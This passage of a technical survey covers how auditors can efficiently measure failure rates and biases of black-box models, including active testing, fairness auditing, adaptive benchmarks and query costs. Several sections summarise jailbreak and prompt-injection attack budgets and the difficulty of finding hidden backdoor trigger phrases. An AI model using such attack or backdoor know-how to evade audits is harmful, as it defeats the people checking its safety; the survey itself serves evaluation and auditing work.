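Using a thousand times as many queries makes the certified distance only two and a half times as large. These distances are also small, since an $\ell_2$ distance of 1 is enough to change one number from 0 to 255, or 1,000 numbers by 8 each. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies of each picture and a network they had trained on noisy pictures. Their smoothed classifier labelled 67% of ImageNet pictures correctly before any attack, and 49% correctly with a certificate to a distance of 0.5.

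Most classifiers were not trained on noisy pictures and often mislabel them, which makes $p$ low. In *Denoised Smoothing*, Salman, Sun and colleagues (2020) put a second network in front of the classifier to remove the noise. For a ResNet-50 they treated as a black box, this raised the share of pictures certified at 0.5 from 4% to 31%. They also issued certificates for smoothed versions of four commercial services, from Microsoft, Google, Amazon and Clarifai, using 100 pictures and 100 noisy copies of each picture.

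The certificate covers $G$, including any noise-removing network, but not the original $C$, as Salman and colleagues state explicitly. $C$ could mislabel a picture almost identical to $x$, and if such pictures are rare enough, none of the noisy copies would reveal it. So the auditor can make an absence claim about $G$, with 99.9% confidence for each picture, but only a rate claim about $C$, such as that it gives the same label to at least 93.3% of noisy copies. The certificate protects customers only if the provider deploys $G$ and answers each request by a vote over many noisy copies, which multiplies the computation needed for every answer.

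### Why text is harder

These methods depend on making arbitrarily small changes to the input. Gradient estimation measures the effect of tiny shifts, boundary attacks find points between two images, and smoothing adds noise that leaves the content recognisable. Words can't be changed by such small amounts, which is also an obstacle for ALOPEX and CMA-ES.

A distance limit is also less useful for text. Two pictures within the limit normally show the same thing, but removing one word from "Never mix bleach and vinegar" turns a warning into advice that could poison someone. Two questions that differ by only a few words may therefore need different answers, so the auditor needs a judge for the questions as well as the answers.

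## Choosing queries to measure how often a model fails

One transcript is enough to show that the retailer's chatbot can give dangerous advice. A regulator may also want to know how often it does so, and measuring a rate of 1 in 10,000 from a random sample of customer questions takes tens of thousands of queries. An auditor can use fewer queries by concentrating them where failures seem likely, but then has to correct the estimated rate for the uneven sampling.

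### From active learning to active testing

Active learning is a family of methods for training a model when labels are expensive. A label is the correct answer for an example, such as a doctor's diagnosis of a scan. The learning program chooses an example, gets its label, updates its predictions and chooses again. Suppose a lender approves every applicant whose income exceeds a secret threshold, and a program has to find the threshold. If there are 1,000 possible thresholds, querying the middle remaining one each time rules out about half of them whatever the answer, so ten queries are enough. Random queries would often be about incomes that earlier answers had already settled.

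Kossen, Farquhar and colleagues (2021), in *Active Testing*, apply the same idea to measuring a finished model's error, and show that this requires different queries from those used for learning. Suppose a chatbot answers a certain question dangerously half the time, at random. A learning program gains little by asking it again, because more data won't make the answer predictable. An auditor still has to ask such questions, because the dangerous answers count towards the failure rate. In one of their tests, a simple rule that counts all uncertainty did better than a popular active-learning rule that counts only the uncertainty more data could remove.

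### Correcting for the choice of queries

Suppose the chatbot fails only on dosing questions, in which customers ask how much of a product to use. These make up 2% of customers' questions, and the chatbot answers 0.5% of them dangerously, which gives the overall failure rate of 1 in 10,000. The table shows three ways to allocate 3,000 queries.

| Dosing questions | Other questions | Expected failures | Failures per 10,000 queries |
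|---|---|---|---|
| 60 (random sampling) | 2,940 | 0.3 | 1 |
| 1,500 | 1,500 | 7.5 | 25 |
| 3,000 | 0 | 15 | 50 |

An auditor who uses every query on dosing questions can expect to find 50 times as many failures as one who samples at random. This is the best plan for showing that failures exist, but it leaves 98% of the traffic untested. As far as the auditor knows, the overall failure rate could be anything from 1 in 10,000 to 98%.

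The even split tests both kinds of question, but a plain average of its results is 25 times too high, because dosing questions make up half the sample and only 2% of the traffic. Importance weighting corrects this. Let $p(x)$ be the share of customers' questions that are question $x$, $q(x)$ the probability that the auditor draws it, and $r(x)$ the probability of a dangerous answer. The overall failure rate is

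$$R = \sum_x p(x)\, r(x) = \sum_x q(x)\, \frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\, r(x).$$

The second sum is an average over the auditor's own draws, in which each failure counts $p(x)/q(x)$ times. With $n$ queries, and $y_i = 1$ for a dangerous answer and 0 for a safe one, the estimate is therefore

$$\hat R = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{p(x_i)}{q(x_i)}\, y_i.$$

In the even split, a dosing question has a weight of 0.02/0.5 = 0.04 and any other question a weight of 0.98/0.5 = 1.96. The 7.5 expected failures give an estimated failure rate of 7.5 × 0.04 / 3,000, or 1 in 10,000. The estimate's standard error (its typical distance from the true rate) is about 0.4 in 10,000, compared with 1.8 in 10,000 for random sampling. Random sampling would need 75,000 queries to be as precise.

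This large saving depends on the model not failing on other kinds of question. A single dangerous answer to one of those questions would add 6.5 in 10,000 to the estimate. Even if all 1,500 answers to them are safe, the auditor cannot rule out a failure rate of about 1 in 500 on such questions, which would make the overall rate about 20 times higher than estimated. The formula also works only if $q(x)$ is above zero for every question the model might fail on, so an auditor who asked only about dosing cannot use weighting to account for failures on other questions.

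In an adaptive search, the probabilities change after every answer. Kossen and colleagues handle this with a weighting that some of them had earlier developed for active learning. The auditor has a pool of $N$ questions, enough budget for $M$ of them, and sends each at most once. At step $m$, the auditor draws question $i_m$ with probability $q_m(i_m)$ and records its loss $\ell_{i_m}$, which here is 1 for a dangerous answer and 0 otherwise. Dividing the loss by the probability gives an estimate of the total loss among all the questions not yet sent. Adding the losses already seen and dividing by $N$ gives an estimate of the failure rate:

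$$\hat R_m = \frac{1}{N}\left(\frac{\ell_{i_m}}{q_m(i_m)} + \sum_{t<m} \ell_{i_t}\right).$$

Each $\hat R_m$ is correct on average whatever the earlier answers were, because the auditor sets the probabilities before making the draw. Any average of them with weights fixed in advance is then correct on average too. Kossen and colleagues use the weights that turn the result into a plain average when every draw is uniform:

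$$\hat R = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} v_m\, \ell_{i_m}, \qquad v_m = 1 + \left(\frac{u_m}{q_m(i_m)} - 1\right)\frac{N-M}{N-m}.$$

Here $u_m = 1/(N-m+1)$ is the probability of picking each remaining question in a uniform draw. If the auditor draws uniformly, $q_m = u_m$, so the bracketed term is zero and the weight $v_m$ is 1. If the pool is much larger than the budget, $v_m$ is close to $1/(N q_m)$, the same ratio of traffic share to sampling probability as before.

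The auditor must therefore choose questions at random and record the probability of choosing each one. If they always send the question that looks most suspicious, they have no probabilities with which to correct the estimated failure rate. Kossen and colleagues also give every question a minimum probability, so that no single answer can have a very large weight.

### Where to sample

Ideally, an auditor would draw each question with a probability proportional to its loss. Every draw, once weighted to correct for the uneven sampling, would then give the exact failure rate, but this requires already knowing which questions fail. Kossen and colleagues instead train a surrogate model to predict the loss and draw questions in proportion to the prediction. A poor surrogate makes the estimate less precise, but the weights keep it correct on average.

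In tests on image classifiers, active testing moderately reduced the number of labels needed. It needed about a quarter as many as random sampling on two standard image datasets, and about half as many on CIFAR-100, a harder one. The results depended heavily on the choice of surrogate. When the researchers used one network's own uncertainty to choose the images, the estimate was worse than with random sampling. The best surrogate for that network was a random forest, a very different type of model that takes little compute. It made different mistakes from the network, so it could reveal the network's mistakes.

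These savings are in the number of labels needed. Kossen and colleagues could run the classifier on every picture for free and paid only for the correct labels, whereas an outside auditor also pays for the target model's answers. The auditor's surrogate would therefore have to predict from the question alone whether the target will fail, which is harder than predicting it after seeing the answer.

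The best sampling rule is also more cautious than it might seem. Ashouritaklimi, Kilian and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Active Testing*, recommend drawing in proportion to the root mean square of the predicted loss instead of its average. For a yes-or-no failure, this is the square root of the failure probability. The two rules agree when the surrogate is certain which questions will fail, but they differ greatly for rare, random failures. Suppose the chatbot also fails on 1 in 100,000 of the other questions, and the auditor's surrogate predicts both rates correctly:

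| Sampling rule | Share of queries on dosing | Standard error, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2% | 1.9 |
| Proportional to failure probability | 91% | 1.9 |
| Proportional to its square root | 31% | 0.8 |

Drawing queries in proportion to their failure probability is no better than random sampling here. It leaves fewer than 300 queries for the other 98% of traffic, so each of those queries has a weight of about 11, and the small chance of a failure among them accounts for nearly all the error. If queries are drawn in proportion to the square root of the failure probability instead, even a small estimated probability for the rest of the traffic is enough to send most of the queries there.

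A surrogate can also help after the queries are in. The simplest method is to let it predict the result for every question in the pool and average the predictions. But if the surrogate wrongly treats limescale questions as safe, that mistake goes straight into the estimate. Ashouritaklimi and colleagues avoid this by using the predictions only to reduce noise. If $c_i$ is the predicted loss for question $i$ and $\bar c$ is the average prediction over the pool, then for any number $\lambda$

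$$R = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(\ell_i - \lambda(c_i - \bar c)\big),$$

because the differences $c_i - \bar c$ add up to zero. Their method applies the weights $v_m$ to the terms of this sum. If the predictions are good, the terms vary less than the raw losses, so a sample of them gives a more precise average. With the best $\lambda$, the variance falls by a factor of $1-\rho^2$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the weighted estimate and the same estimate calculated from the predictions. A correlation of 0.8 cuts the variance to 36%, which is worth almost three times as many queries. With poor predictions, a badly chosen $\lambda$ can make the estimate worse than if the auditor had ignored them.

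Ashouritaklimi and colleagues also provide confidence intervals, but these become exact only as the number of labels grows, so an auditor who has seen seven failures should not rely on them heavily.

### When the auditor knows what kind of model it is

Knowing what kind of rule the model uses can save far more queries than weighting does. An auditor who knows that the lender uses an income threshold can find it with ten queries. If the auditor also knows how incomes are distributed among men and women, they can then calculate the gap between the two groups' approval rates with no more queries.

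*Active Fairness Auditing* (Yan and Zhang, 2022) developed the theory of such audits. It assumes the auditor knows a class of models that includes the target, such as all income thresholds. The version space is the set of models in that class that agree with every answer so far. Each query shrinks this set, and the auditor can stop when all the remaining models have nearly the same gap, even if they still disagree about individual applicants.

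Random sampling takes on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$ queries to estimate the gap to within $\epsilon$, or about 2,500 for an error of 0.02. Yan and Zhang show that the best method takes about $\min(d, 1/\epsilon^2)$ queries, ignoring logarithmic factors, if the target is a linear classifier whose $d$ features are normally distributed within each group. With 20 features, that is a few dozen to a few hundred queries. But for a sufficiently flexible class of models, they prove that random sampling is close to the best possible in the worst case, because the answers about some applicants may give no information about the rest.

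Yan and Zhang distinguish two guarantees. Direct estimation requires an estimate within $\epsilon$ of the target's true gap. A manipulation-proof estimate must also be within $\epsilon$ of the gap for every other model in the version space, so it stays accurate even if the company later switches to another model that gives the same answers to the auditor's queries.

The second guarantee can require far more queries. Suppose a lender rejects everyone in one group, the other group has 1,000 people, and the class allows any pattern of decisions about them. A few dozen random queries will probably estimate the gap to within 0.25. But the lender could afterwards keep its decisions about those people and reverse all the others. To rule out a change of more than 0.25, the auditor has to query at least half the group.

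Yan and Zhang left open how many queries an auditor needs to measure a gap without reconstructing the model. Ajarra and Basu (2026) answer this in *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes*. Their method learns only how the model's outputs compare between members of different groups. The number of queries it needs depends partly on what they call the inter-group star number, which is large if the result of one comparison could change without affecting the others. Limiting the audit to comparisons also protects the company, since someone who can reconstruct a model from its answers can copy it. Ajarra and Basu prove that choosing a limited set of comparisons that would identify the model is computationally hard, and they extend the method to owners who disguise their bias.

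These guarantees assume that the target belongs to the class the auditor has in mind. Auditors usually do not know the exact form of a commercial language model, and any class broad enough to include it would be extremely flexible.

### BAFA: two surrogates that disagree

The Bounded Active Fairness Auditor (BAFA), which Hartmann and colleagues developed, adapts the version space to language models by replacing the known class with a small language model called BERT. It measures how well the target ranks examples. In toxicity detection, for instance, the AUC for a group is the probability that a random toxic comment about that group gets a higher score than a random harmless one. The audit estimates the difference between the AUCs of two groups, as follows:

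1. The auditor assembles a pool of comments and knows for each one whether it is toxic and which group it concerns. They query the target on one comment from every combination of group and label.
2. The version space consists of all versions of BERT whose scores are within 0.01 of the target's on every comment queried so far.
3. BAFA trains two surrogates within this space, one with the largest gap it can find and one with the smallest. Their two gaps form an interval, and the midpoint is the estimate.
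4. It compares the two surrogates' scores on the remaining comments and queries the 16 on which they differ most, with an adjustment to keep the mix of groups and labels close to that of the pool.
5. It repeats the last three steps until the interval is narrow enough or the budget runs out.

If one surrogate gives a comment a toxicity score of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.2, the target's score must contradict at least one of them. That surrogate drops out of the version space, and the interval usually shrinks.

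Hartmann and colleagues tested BAFA on two targets, with 20 runs each. The first was a toxicity classifier that scored comments from CivilComments, a collection of comments on news sites. They had deliberately biased it, producing a gap of about 0.14. The second was OpenAI's GPT-4.1-mini, which judged from short biographies whether someone was a professor. Its gap between men and women was 0.02 to 0.045. The table gives the number of queries after which the average error first fell below a tolerance. Stratified sampling draws at random within each group. The method in the fourth column chooses its queries this way but uses BAFA's two surrogates.

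| Target | Tolerance | BAFA | Surrogates, stratified queries | Stratified sampling alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CivilComments classifier | 0.02 | 144 | 457 | 5,956 |
| CivilComments classifier | 0.05 | 80 | 137 | 452 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.02 | 340 | 512 | 1,748 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.05 | 148 | 210 | 212 |

The largest reduction in queries is a factor of 41, and most of it comes from the surrogates. They cut the number from 5,956 to 457 before the auditor chose any queries adaptively, and choosing queries by disagreement then cut it to 144. The figure of 5,956 is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from 1,268 to 7,652.

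The CivilComments test was also unusually favourable because the target was a version of BERT, the same architecture as the surrogates. On GPT-4.1-mini, BAFA reduced the number of queries by a factor of five at the stricter tolerance but only 1.4 at the looser one. At the looser tolerance, a simpler method that used Bayesian optimisation without the two surrogates needed 100 queries, fewer than BAFA. It was also more accurate after 1,000 queries, with an average error of 0.012 against BAFA's 0.018. After 100 queries, BAFA was less accurate than stratified sampling, with an error of 0.098 against 0.058.

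A tolerance of 0.05 is too loose to be much of a test on GPT-4.1-mini. The model's true gap was at most 0.045, so an auditor who reported a gap of zero without sending any queries would have been within the tolerance.

### How far to trust BAFA's interval

Hartmann and colleagues describe the interval as a certificate. In principle, it must contain the true gap if the version space includes a surrogate that behaves like the target and training finds the largest and smallest gaps. The interval contained the true gap in 95.4% of rounds on CivilComments, but in only 33.3% on GPT-4.1-mini. BERT probably could not imitate the larger model closely enough, so the surrogates could agree and both be wrong. When the interval missed, it was off by about 0.01 on average, which is a large error for a gap of 0.02 to 0.045. Hartmann and colleagues advise against treating the interval as a guarantee when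 the surrogate and the target have different architectures.

An auditor can't check this coverage in a real audit, because that requires knowing the true gap. But they can set aside some queries for a random sample and see whether its result is consistent with the interval. Importance weighting can't correct BAFA's estimate, because BAFA always picks the comments with the highest disagreement instead of drawing them at random.

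Besides query access, BAFA requires a labelled pool (about 50,000 examples in each test), a target that returns scores, and several hours on a powerful graphics processor for each run. It is also poorly suited to rare failures, since an error of 0.02 is 200 times the retailer's failure rate of 1 in 10,000.

### Benchmarks that adapt to the model

A benchmark is a standard set of test questions, or items. Developers usually give every model the same items, although a strong model will get nearly all the easy ones right and a weak model will get nearly all the hard ones wrong. Some school and university exams avoid this waste by choosing each question according to the student's earlier answers. They rely on item response theory, which in a common version gives the probability that model $i$ answers item $j$ correctly as

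$$P_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-a_j(\theta_i - b_j)}}.$$

Here $\theta_i$ is the model's ability, $b_j$ is the item's difficulty, and $a_j$ is its discrimination, which measures how sharply the item separates stronger models from weaker ones. The amount that an item reveals about ability is its Fisher information,

$$I_j = a_j^2\, P_{ij}\,(1 - P_{ij}).$$

For a model with an ability of 0, an item with difficulty 0 and discrimination 1 provides 0.25 units of information. If the difficulty were 3, the model would almost certainly fail and the item would provide only 0.045 units. An item with difficulty 0 and discrimination 2 provides 1 unit, as much as 22 of the hard items.

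In *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking*, Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues (2025) applied this to six benchmarks of knowledge and reasoning. They estimated the difficulty and discrimination of every item from the results of 102 earlier models. Their method, Fluid Benchmarking, then gives a new model the item that is most informative at its current estimated ability, updates the estimate and repeats. To test whether the scores reflected more than performance on one benchmark, they used each model's score on one benchmark to predict its rank on another that tests the same ability. The table shows how many places off the predictions were, on average.

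| Items | Random items, plain score | Random items, estimated ability | Fluid Benchmarking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20.0 | 14.1 | 10.1 |
| 50 | 15.2 | 11.1 | 8.8 |
| 100 | 16.9 | 10.6 | 8.7 |
| 500 | 9.1 | 8.4 | 8.3 |

Fifty adaptively chosen items predicted ranks slightly better than 500 random items with a plain score. Much of the improvement came from the method's scoring, which also helps with random items. Adaptive choice mattered most when there were few items. Fluid Benchmarking also avoided faulty items, because a question with a wrong answer key tends to have low discrimination. On MMLU, a large test of general knowledge, a random set of 100 items contained 0.75 mislabelled items on average, and an adaptive set contained 0.01.

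Spagliardi, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory*, tried the method on six safety benchmarks, scoring answers as safe or unsafe instead of correct or incorrect. On AIR-Bench 2024, which has 5,694 items, six adaptively chosen items reproduced the full ranking of models with a correlation of 0.91, using 99.9% fewer items than the whole benchmark. But 38 random items gave a correlation of 0.93, so adaptive selection reduced the number of items by at most a factor of about six compared with random selection. On HarmBench, random items did as well as adaptive ones. On SafetyBench, about 556 random items gave a correlation of 0.90, while 3,000 adaptively chosen items gave only 0.82.

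These tests measure how models rank, not how often they fail. The adaptive method tends to choose items that the model has about an even chance of passing, so the share of these items it fails is a poor estimate of its overall failure rate. An auditor can use the fitted formula to predict the model's score on the full benchmark, but the prediction applies only to that benchmark's items, which may be quite unlike customers' questions.

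The prediction also depends on the formula fitting a model that wasn't used to estimate it. Hofmann and colleagues note that all items no earlier model could answer get the same maximum difficulty, so the test can't tell them apart when evaluating a stronger model and needs regular updates. The formula also reduces each model to a single ability. Spagliardi and colleagues point out that this may not capture safety, since a model can reliably refuse harmful requests and still obey malicious instructions hidden in a document.

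This is a serious problem for an auditor looking for an unusual fault. Suppose every earlier model answered the dosing questions safely. The formula would treat those questions as very easy and almost uninformative, so an adaptive test would rarely choose them. The retailer's chatbot could earn a high safety score without being asked how much drain cleaner to use.

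## When adaptive search saves queries and when it does not

Adaptive search saves queries when the auditor can learn about untried inputs from the answers to earlier queries. How much the auditor can learn this way depends mostly on the target model. In the best case, an auditor needs ten queries instead of the thousand needed with a fixed list, and in the worst case, adapting saves no queries.

### A threshold and a trigger phrase

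Suppose the retailer's chatbot gives safe advice about small amounts of drain cleaner but dangerous advice above some amount between 0 and 1,000 millilitres. The auditor wants to find that amount to the nearest millilitre. As with the lender's income threshold, ten queries are enough with binary search, where each query tests the middle of the remaining range. An auditor who has to write all the queries beforehand doesn't know which half will matter, so they have to ask about every amount to guarantee the same precision, which takes nearly 1,000 queries. Dasgupta explains in *Coarse sample complexity bounds for active learning* that learning a threshold to within an error of $\epsilon$ generally takes about $\log(1/\epsilon)$ adaptive queries, compared with about $1/\epsilon$ random ones. Making the error a thousand times smaller therefore takes the adaptive auditor only about ten more queries.

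Now suppose the chatbot gives dangerous advice only when a message contains one particular phrase, which is equally likely to be any of $N$ candidates. Each safe answer rules out one phrase and reveals nothing about the others. Whatever order the auditor chooses, the trigger is equally likely to be in any position, so the average number of queries is

$$\frac{1 + 2 + \cdots + N}{N} = \frac{N+1}{2}.$$

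Adapting cannot reduce the number of queries, because every answer before the last one is the same safe answer. A rule that chooses each phrase based on those answers will produce the same list every time, so it is equivalent to a fixed list. With a million candidates, the search takes 500,000 queries on average, and an auditor with 3,000 queries has a 0.3% chance of success.

Small changes to this second case make it much easier. If the trigger works anywhere in a long message, the auditor can put 1,000 candidates in each one. At most 1,000 messages then cover the whole million, and ten more queries isolate the phrase. Partial successes help even more. Take a three-word trigger from a vocabulary of 1,000 words, which allows a billion phrases. If only the complete phrase has any effect, the search takes 500 million queries on average. If the answer gets slightly worse with each correct word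 in the right place, the auditor can find the words one at a time, in at most 3,000 queries. (Someone who plants a trigger deliberately, such as a cryptographic backdoor, can make sure that it gives no such hints.)

### Measuring how much adapting can help

Many failures fall between these extremes. Dasgupta studies rules that give one answer inside a range and the other outside it. Suppose the chatbot's advice is dangerous only for amounts within a certain range. If the range covers 10% of the possible amounts, random queries find a dangerous answer after about ten attempts, and binary search then locates both ends in at most 20 more. If the range covers a single millilitre, finding it takes about 500 queries. Adaptive search is good for mapping a failure once the auditor has one example, but it doesn't help find that example, because until then all the answers are the same.

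Hanneke (2011), in *Rates of convergence in active learning*, expresses this difference as a number, the disagreement coefficient. The auditor starts with a class of models that includes the target $h$. Let $B(h,r)$ be all the models in the class that differ from the target on at most a fraction $r$ of inputs, and let $\mathrm{DIS}$ be the set of inputs on which at least two of those models disagree. The coefficient is

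$$\theta = \sup_{r>0} \frac{\mathbb{P}\big(\mathrm{DIS}(B(h,r))\big)}{r}.$$

Suppose earlier answers have ruled out every model that differs from the target on more than a fraction $r$ of inputs. The auditor then queries only inputs on which the remaining models disagree, which make up at most a fraction $\theta r$ of all inputs. A model that is wrong on a fraction $r$ of all inputs is wrong on at least $1/\theta$ of these, so around $\theta$ queries will usually expose it. Repeating this halves $r$ each time, so the total is roughly $\theta \log(1/\epsilon)$ queries, multiplied by a factor for the complexity of the model class.

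| What the auditor is looking for | $\theta$ |
|---|---|
| A threshold | 2 |
| A range covering 10% of inputs | 10 |
| A range covering 0.1% of inputs | 1,000 |
| One phrase among a million | 500,000 |

The first three values come from Hanneke's results for evenly distributed inputs, and the last follows from the same definition. For linear rules with $d$ features, Hanneke gives a coefficient that grows only with the square root of $d$.

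The most informative inputs may be very rare. In one of Dasgupta's examples, adding a small fraction of unusual inputs makes a hard problem solvable by binary search, but only if the auditor's pool is large enough to contain some of them. This gives auditors who write their own questions an advantage over those who pick from a log of customer messages.

All this assumes that the auditor knows something about the target. Without that knowledge, no method is better than another. Wolpert and Macready (1997), in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, proved that any two search algorithms perform equally well when averaged over all possible problems, as long as repeated inputs are not counted. If every assignment of scores to inputs is equally likely, the scores seen so far do not help predict the rest.

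Igel and Toussaint describe a sharper version in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*. If all the problems in a set are equally likely, all searches perform equally well on average exactly when shuffling the inputs of any problem in the set always gives another problem in the set. The trigger phrase problem meets this condition, since shuffling the candidates makes a different phrase the trigger. The threshold problem doesn't, because shuffling the amounts destroys their order. Igel and Toussaint add that the kinds of problems people meet in practice are unlikely to satisfy it.

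So the theorem is not an argument against adaptive search, but it does mean that an auditor needs a reason to expect a method to work on a particular target. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) likewise argues that there is no formal justification for expecting an algorithm to do well without an argument that it suits the likely problems. Wolpert and Macready also warn against generalising from a few test problems. For example, a red-teaming method that did well on 2023 chatbots may do badly on a new one that fails for different reasons.

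### What each method relies on

The neuron experiments rely on smoothness, meaning that similar image codes draw similar responses, so a search can improve a picture in small steps. They also rely on the generator to reduce the number of dimensions, which helps only if the smaller space still contains what the neuron responds to. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (Wang and Ponce, 2026) compared a generator that took 4,096 numbers and produced textures with one that took 256 and produced realistic objects. In visual area V4, 37 of 38 searches succeeded with the first generator and 20 of 38 with the second. In a later visual area, the two did about equally well, with 67 and 65 successes in 106 searches.

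Attacks on image classifiers also depend on smoothness, either in the scores or, for label-only attacks, in the boundary between labels.

Adaptive red teaming needs answers that get gradually worse before they become failures. If the target refuses every request in the same words, the search can't tell which prompts came closer to succeeding. *Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) suggests this is why one adaptive attack, AutoDAN-Turbo, succeeded on 92% of harmful requests to a small Llama model but on only 38.5% and 16% with OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. Information from outside the search, such as how offensive the prompt itself is, can partly make up for this. Lee and colleagues found that the offensiveness of a prompt correlated with that of the chatbot's reply at between 0.24 and 0.46, depending on where the prompts came from.

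Active learning relies on a known class of models or on a surrogate that resembles the target. Berrada, Kossen and colleagues (2025) found in *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* that the surrogate can be smaller than the target and doesn't need updating during the test. They could also use it to choose good questions without seeing any of the target's predictions. In that case, the savings come from information already in the surrogate and not from adapting to the target's answers, so an auditor could get them with sampling probabilities fixed beforehand.

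### What noise costs

Binary search becomes unreliable if the chatbot sometimes gives a safe answer above the threshold, because one misleading answer sends the search into the wrong half. The auditor therefore has to repeat queries, and detecting small differences takes a great many repeats.

Suppose a prompt produces dangerous advice either 1% or 2% of the time, and the auditor wants at most about a 5% chance of error either way. A hundred repeats are nowhere near enough. They would produce no failures at all 37% of the time if the rate is 1%, and 13% of the time if it is 2%. The normal approximation gives the number needed as

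$$n \approx \left(\frac{1.645}{0.02 - 0.01}\right)^2 \left(\sqrt{0.01 \times 0.99} + \sqrt{0.02 \times 0.98}\right)^2 \approx 1{,}550,$$

where 1.645 is the number of standard errors that leaves a 5% chance of error on one side. The auditor can then expect about 16 failures at the lower rate and 31 at the higher one. This takes more than half of a 3,000-query budget for a single prompt. Deciding which of two prompts has the higher rate costs about the same, with roughly 800 repeats of each.

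| Failure rates to tell apart | Repeats of the prompt |
|---|---|
| 10% and 20% | 130 |
| 1% and 2% | 1,550 |
| 0.1% and 0.2% | 15,700 |

Adaptive search cannot avoid the repeated queries needed for a precise measurement, but it can limit them to the prompts that matter. *Sequential 1-bit Mean Estimation with Near-Optimal Sample Complexity* (2025) studies how to estimate an average from yes-or-no answers. Adapting helps find the average's rough location, but measuring it precisely still takes a number of samples proportional to $\sigma^2/\epsilon^2$, where $\sigma$ is the size of the noise and $\epsilon$ is the error allowed.

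Suppose an auditor has 100 prompts and wants the one that fails most often. One fails 20% of the time, another 15%, and the other 98 only 1%. Telling 20% from 15% takes about 310 repeats of each prompt, so repeating every prompt equally would take 31,000 queries. The auditor could instead send each prompt 20 times, then continue to 310 repeats only for those that failed at least twice. Usually three or four prompts remain, so the total is about 3,000 queries. However, there is a 7% chance that the first round drops the prompt that fails most often. *On Finding the Largest Mean Among Many* (2013) proves that equal repeats can need far more samples than an adaptive method, because the gap between the top two candidates then determines how many repeats every candidate gets.

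*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) applies a similar idea to prompts that have passed a few tests. It uses those early results, and what similar prompts have in common, to choose which prompts to test more times.

Noise can also change which search method is best. In tests without noise, Xiao and Kreiman found that a finite-difference method, which estimates a gradient from small changes to the image code, beat XDream's genetic algorithm on units in several later layers. With noise like that of real neurons, the finite-difference method did worse than the genetic algorithm in every layer they tested. Small changes to the code make only a small difference to the response, which noise can easily hide, while a genetic algorithm compares pictures that differ much more.

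*Minimax Analysis of Active Learning* (Hanneke and Yang, 2014) found that, in a standard mathematical model of noisy answers, heavy noise largely removes the difference between easy and hard classes of the same complexity. For any such class, active learning still needs fewer labels than random sampling once the required accuracy is high enough. The paper's method repeats queries but limits the repeats on inputs whose answers are close to a coin toss. An auditor who only wants to know whether a prompt fails more than half the time should likewise limit repeats on prompts that fail about half the time.

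### What a query count leaves out

Published query counts usually cover only part of what a search costs. A fair account would list at least these items separately:

- queries to the target, including failed attempts and repeats
- queries used to train the searcher, on the target or on other models
- calls to the judge
- labels, such as the correct answer to each test question
- the time people spend writing prompts and checking answers

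Even the count of target queries can be misleading. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) tested an attack that explores several versions of a conversation at once. The experiment made more than 97,000 queries, including calls to the attacking model and the judge, but the saved transcripts contain only the successful paths. The total for 100 harmful behaviours ranged from under 1,400 on the most vulnerable models to over 24,000 on resistant ones, so a query count depends as much on the target as on the method.

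Which method does better can also depend on the query budget. He et al. compared 11 jailbreak attacks, which try to get a model to comply with harmful requests it would normally refuse. With five queries per request to a small Llama model, an attack in which a language model writes and refines the prompts succeeded on 60.5% of requests, while trying random variations of each prompt succeeded on 43.5%. With 100 queries per request, random variation did better, succeeding on 96% of requests compared with 91.5% for the language model attack.

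Across five target models, eight handwritten templates succeeded on 90.7% of requests on average, a higher rate than six of the seven attacks that used a language model and up to 100 queries. But the count of eight queries overstates the templates' efficiency because it leaves out the work of inventing them.

Calls to the judges can cost more than calls to the target model. In *AutoRISE* (2026), three judges scored every answer and accounted for 54% to 72% of the spending. A person judging 3,000 answers at one minute each would take 50 hours.

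The number of labels can also differ widely from the number of queries. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) estimates failure rates as low as a few in 100,000 from 1,024 labelled answers. But it also has to scan unlabelled answers to decide where to take that sample, and one of its tests used versions of the model saved earlier and later in training. An outside auditor would have to pay for the scan's queries and normally cannot get the saved versions.

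### Why a trained investigator looks cheap

An investigator can learn general strategies during training and then need only a few attempts for each new behaviour. If training takes $T$ queries and each behaviour then takes $c$, the average over $k$ behaviours is

$$\frac{T}{k} + c.$$

A paper that reports only $c$ leaves out most of the queries unless $k$ is large. *Agent Against Agent* (2026) gives the example of training an attacker by reinforcement learning with 10,000 queries to the target, which can cost more than $100 for a model such as GPT-5. Suppose the trained attacker then needs 25 attempts per behaviour, while a search that starts from nothing needs 500. Training saves queries overall only if the auditor tests at least 22 behaviours. *Agent Against Agent* also notes that such attackers often transfer poorly, and if the attacker doesn't work on the next model, the auditor has to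 repeat the training.

Training an investigator on an open model, as Li and colleagues did with Llama 3.1 8B, uses none of the query budget for a commercial target. This helps when the provider limits queries, but the auditor still pays for the computing.

Some recent papers report the money or target runs used for training. The two AutoRISE runs that searched for attack strategies cost $116, and testing the finished strategies on another model costs $1 to $3. *Toward Metacognitive One-Shot Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) studies prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an AI agent reads. Its one-query methods run the target 200 times on 200 test cases, whereas two rival methods that adapt during the test use 1,000 runs. A fair comparison must also count the runs used for training, which the paper lists separately. *Agent Against Agent* reports that training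 its own attacker cost about $20, excluding about $115 worth of calls to the attacking model that were covered by a subscription.

Researchers disagree about the best common unit for comparing attacks. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) compares prompt-injection attacks by computing time. Including training, one attempt takes 0.6 seconds on a graphics processor with its own method, which needs no training, and 2.9 to 14.5 seconds with the three rival methods. He et al. prefer to count queries to the target and to report calls to the attacking model separately. Outsiders don't know how much computation a closed model uses, and more computing power won't help an attacker whose account the provider has blocked. For an outside auditor, queries are the better main unit because the provider can limit them, but the auditor may run out of money or staff time first.

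### The four traditions side by side

The table gives one result from each tradition.

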